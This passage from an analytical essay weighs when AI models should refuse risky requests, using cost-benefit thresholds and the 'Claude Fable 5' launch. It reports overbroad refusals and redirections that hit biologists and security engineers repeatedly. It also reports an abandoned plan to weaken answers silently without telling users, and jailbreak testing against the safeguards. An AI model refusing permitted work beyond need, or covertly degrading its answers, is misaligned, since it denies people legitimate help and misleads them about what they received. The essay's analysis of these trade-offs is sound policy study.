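(1 − p)B − pH

Refusing is therefore better when

p > B / (B + H)

The same kind of calculation gives the confidence threshold for answering an uncertain question. In the table, B is 1. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model refuses for each harmful one it stops when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

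| Harm (H) | Refuse above this probability | Harmless refusals per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 1,000,000 | About one in a million | 1,000,000 |

Refusing thousands of harmless requests in order to block one harmful one may be well worth it if the possible harm is an epidemic, but it would be absurd if it's a stolen password.

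The companies' rules for their models reflect both sides of this calculation. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic treats excessive caution as a real drawback, but it also accepts that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one requester in a million could use the answer to cause harm. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions by default and to treat no topic as off limits outside a set of specific restrictions.

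High stakes can make it rational to refuse a whole topic. Suppose a million people ask about a dangerous subject and ten of them are planning an attack. If answering a harmless user brings a benefit (B) of 1 and answering an attacker causes a harm (H) of 1,000,000, refusing everyone gives up 999,990 units of benefit and prevents 10 million units of harm.

With a better filter, refusing everyone would no longer be the best policy. If the filter could place all ten attackers in a group of 50,000 requests, refusing only that group would prevent the same harm and give up just 49,990 units of benefit. Refusing the other 950,000 requests would then be an avoidable loss, even though refusing everyone is still better than answering everyone. But the filter has to catch all ten attackers. If it misses one, answering the remaining 950,000 requests does slightly more harm than good, and refusing the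 whole topic is again the better policy.

### Weak points in the argument

Nobody knows H. Suppose it is almost certainly 99 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being 1,000,000. Its average is then about 1,100, nearly all of it from the unlikely catastrophe, and the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.09%. A developer could justify almost any refusal this way by imagining a large enough disaster, so the argument needs evidence that the model would help someone cause it.

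Refusals also harm people. A security engineer may be trying to repair a hospital's software before criminals break into it, but setting B at 1 treats every harmless request as a minor convenience. With H at 1,000,000, increasing B from 1 to 1,000 raises the threshold from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The losses are also uneven, because the same engineers and biologists run into refusals repeatedly.

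If the information is available elsewhere, H should include only the harm that the model adds. If nine in ten attackers would find the same answer with a search engine, H falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. But harmless users can use search engines too, and if B also falls by nine tenths, the threshold returns to 1%. Public availability therefore weakens the case for refusing only if attackers can replace the model's help more easily than other people can.

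### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this decision when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to do serious damage if misused. Its biology skills were also dual-use. For example, the underlying model could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

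Safety classifiers therefore filter requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. At launch, this happened with most biology and chemistry requests.

A user loses less when an older model answers a request than when the request is refused, which changes the threshold. B becomes the benefit the user loses by getting the older model's answer, and H becomes the harm the switch prevents. If the older model provides 80% of the benefit and can't help with the attack at all, B falls from 1 to 0.2, H stays at 99, and the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.2%. A developer with a good older model should therefore redirect more requests than it should refuse if refusal were the only option.

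Anthropic reported that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average can hide a much larger effect on some users. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filters redirected all of them, the average would be 3%, but a biologist would get the older model every time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

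There is some evidence that the filters worked. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of public testing, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test.

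Anthropic acknowledged that the filters were stricter than ideal. It wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Two months later, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Users should now see far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

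If the new filters stop as much harm as the old ones, two more months of work could have avoided most of the original switches. The 85% figure doesn't show whether they do, because it measures how often the filters step in, not how many dangerous requests they miss. Waiting for better filters would also have meant that nobody could use Fable 5 at all in the meantime.

Developers had complained about the interventions. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. Axios also reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after that day's update. The 85% reduction it reported for biology and medicine is probably the same improvement Anthropic had announced in August, since the figures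 match.

### Losses that users cannot see

Anthropic initially handled requests about developing advanced AI models differently. According to the company's description, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests without telling the user. They could do this by changing the prompt or adjusting the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

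Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Fortune (2026) reported within a day of the launch that Anthropic had reversed the policy. In a statement that Willison also quotes, the company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible.

The original plan was a problem because it hid the loss from users, however small the share of traffic. A user who knows that an older model has answered can check the result or use another service, but a researcher who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may trust it, and may also publish a test that understates what the model can do. A hidden loss can therefore do more harm than a visible one of the same size, and nobody outside the company can measure whether it was justified.

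### More access for verified users

A developer can reduce the loss by finding out who is asking. Suppose one request in 100,000 on some topic comes from an attacker, and the threshold for refusing is one in a million. If checking identity and employer lowers the rate to one in 10 million among approved users, the model should answer them and can keep refusing everyone else.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on this basis. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but without some of the safeguards. Anthropic initially offered it to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. It also announced a programme for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry filters but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Lifting safeguards for approved users spares them much of the loss without changing the model.

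These programmes help only people who can get in. The biology programme was to start with a small number of researchers from life science organisations, so a student or an independent security researcher with an equally good reason for asking could still get the older model. Criminals can also steal an approved user's account, which raises the probability of harm from approved accounts.

Verification can also fail completely. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans the order allowed to use them. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

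### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filters and access programmes work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, so its developer has more reason to limit what the model can do. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

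The new model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, which suggests that the change hinders both defenders and attackers only modestly. Moonshot lowered the hacking score on purpose, so the loss would be needless only if Kimi also got worse at ordinary programming.

Moonshot can't restore the missing ability for approved defenders by switching off a filter. The defenders would have to train the model on the missing material themselves, and an attacker with the same data and computing power could do that too.
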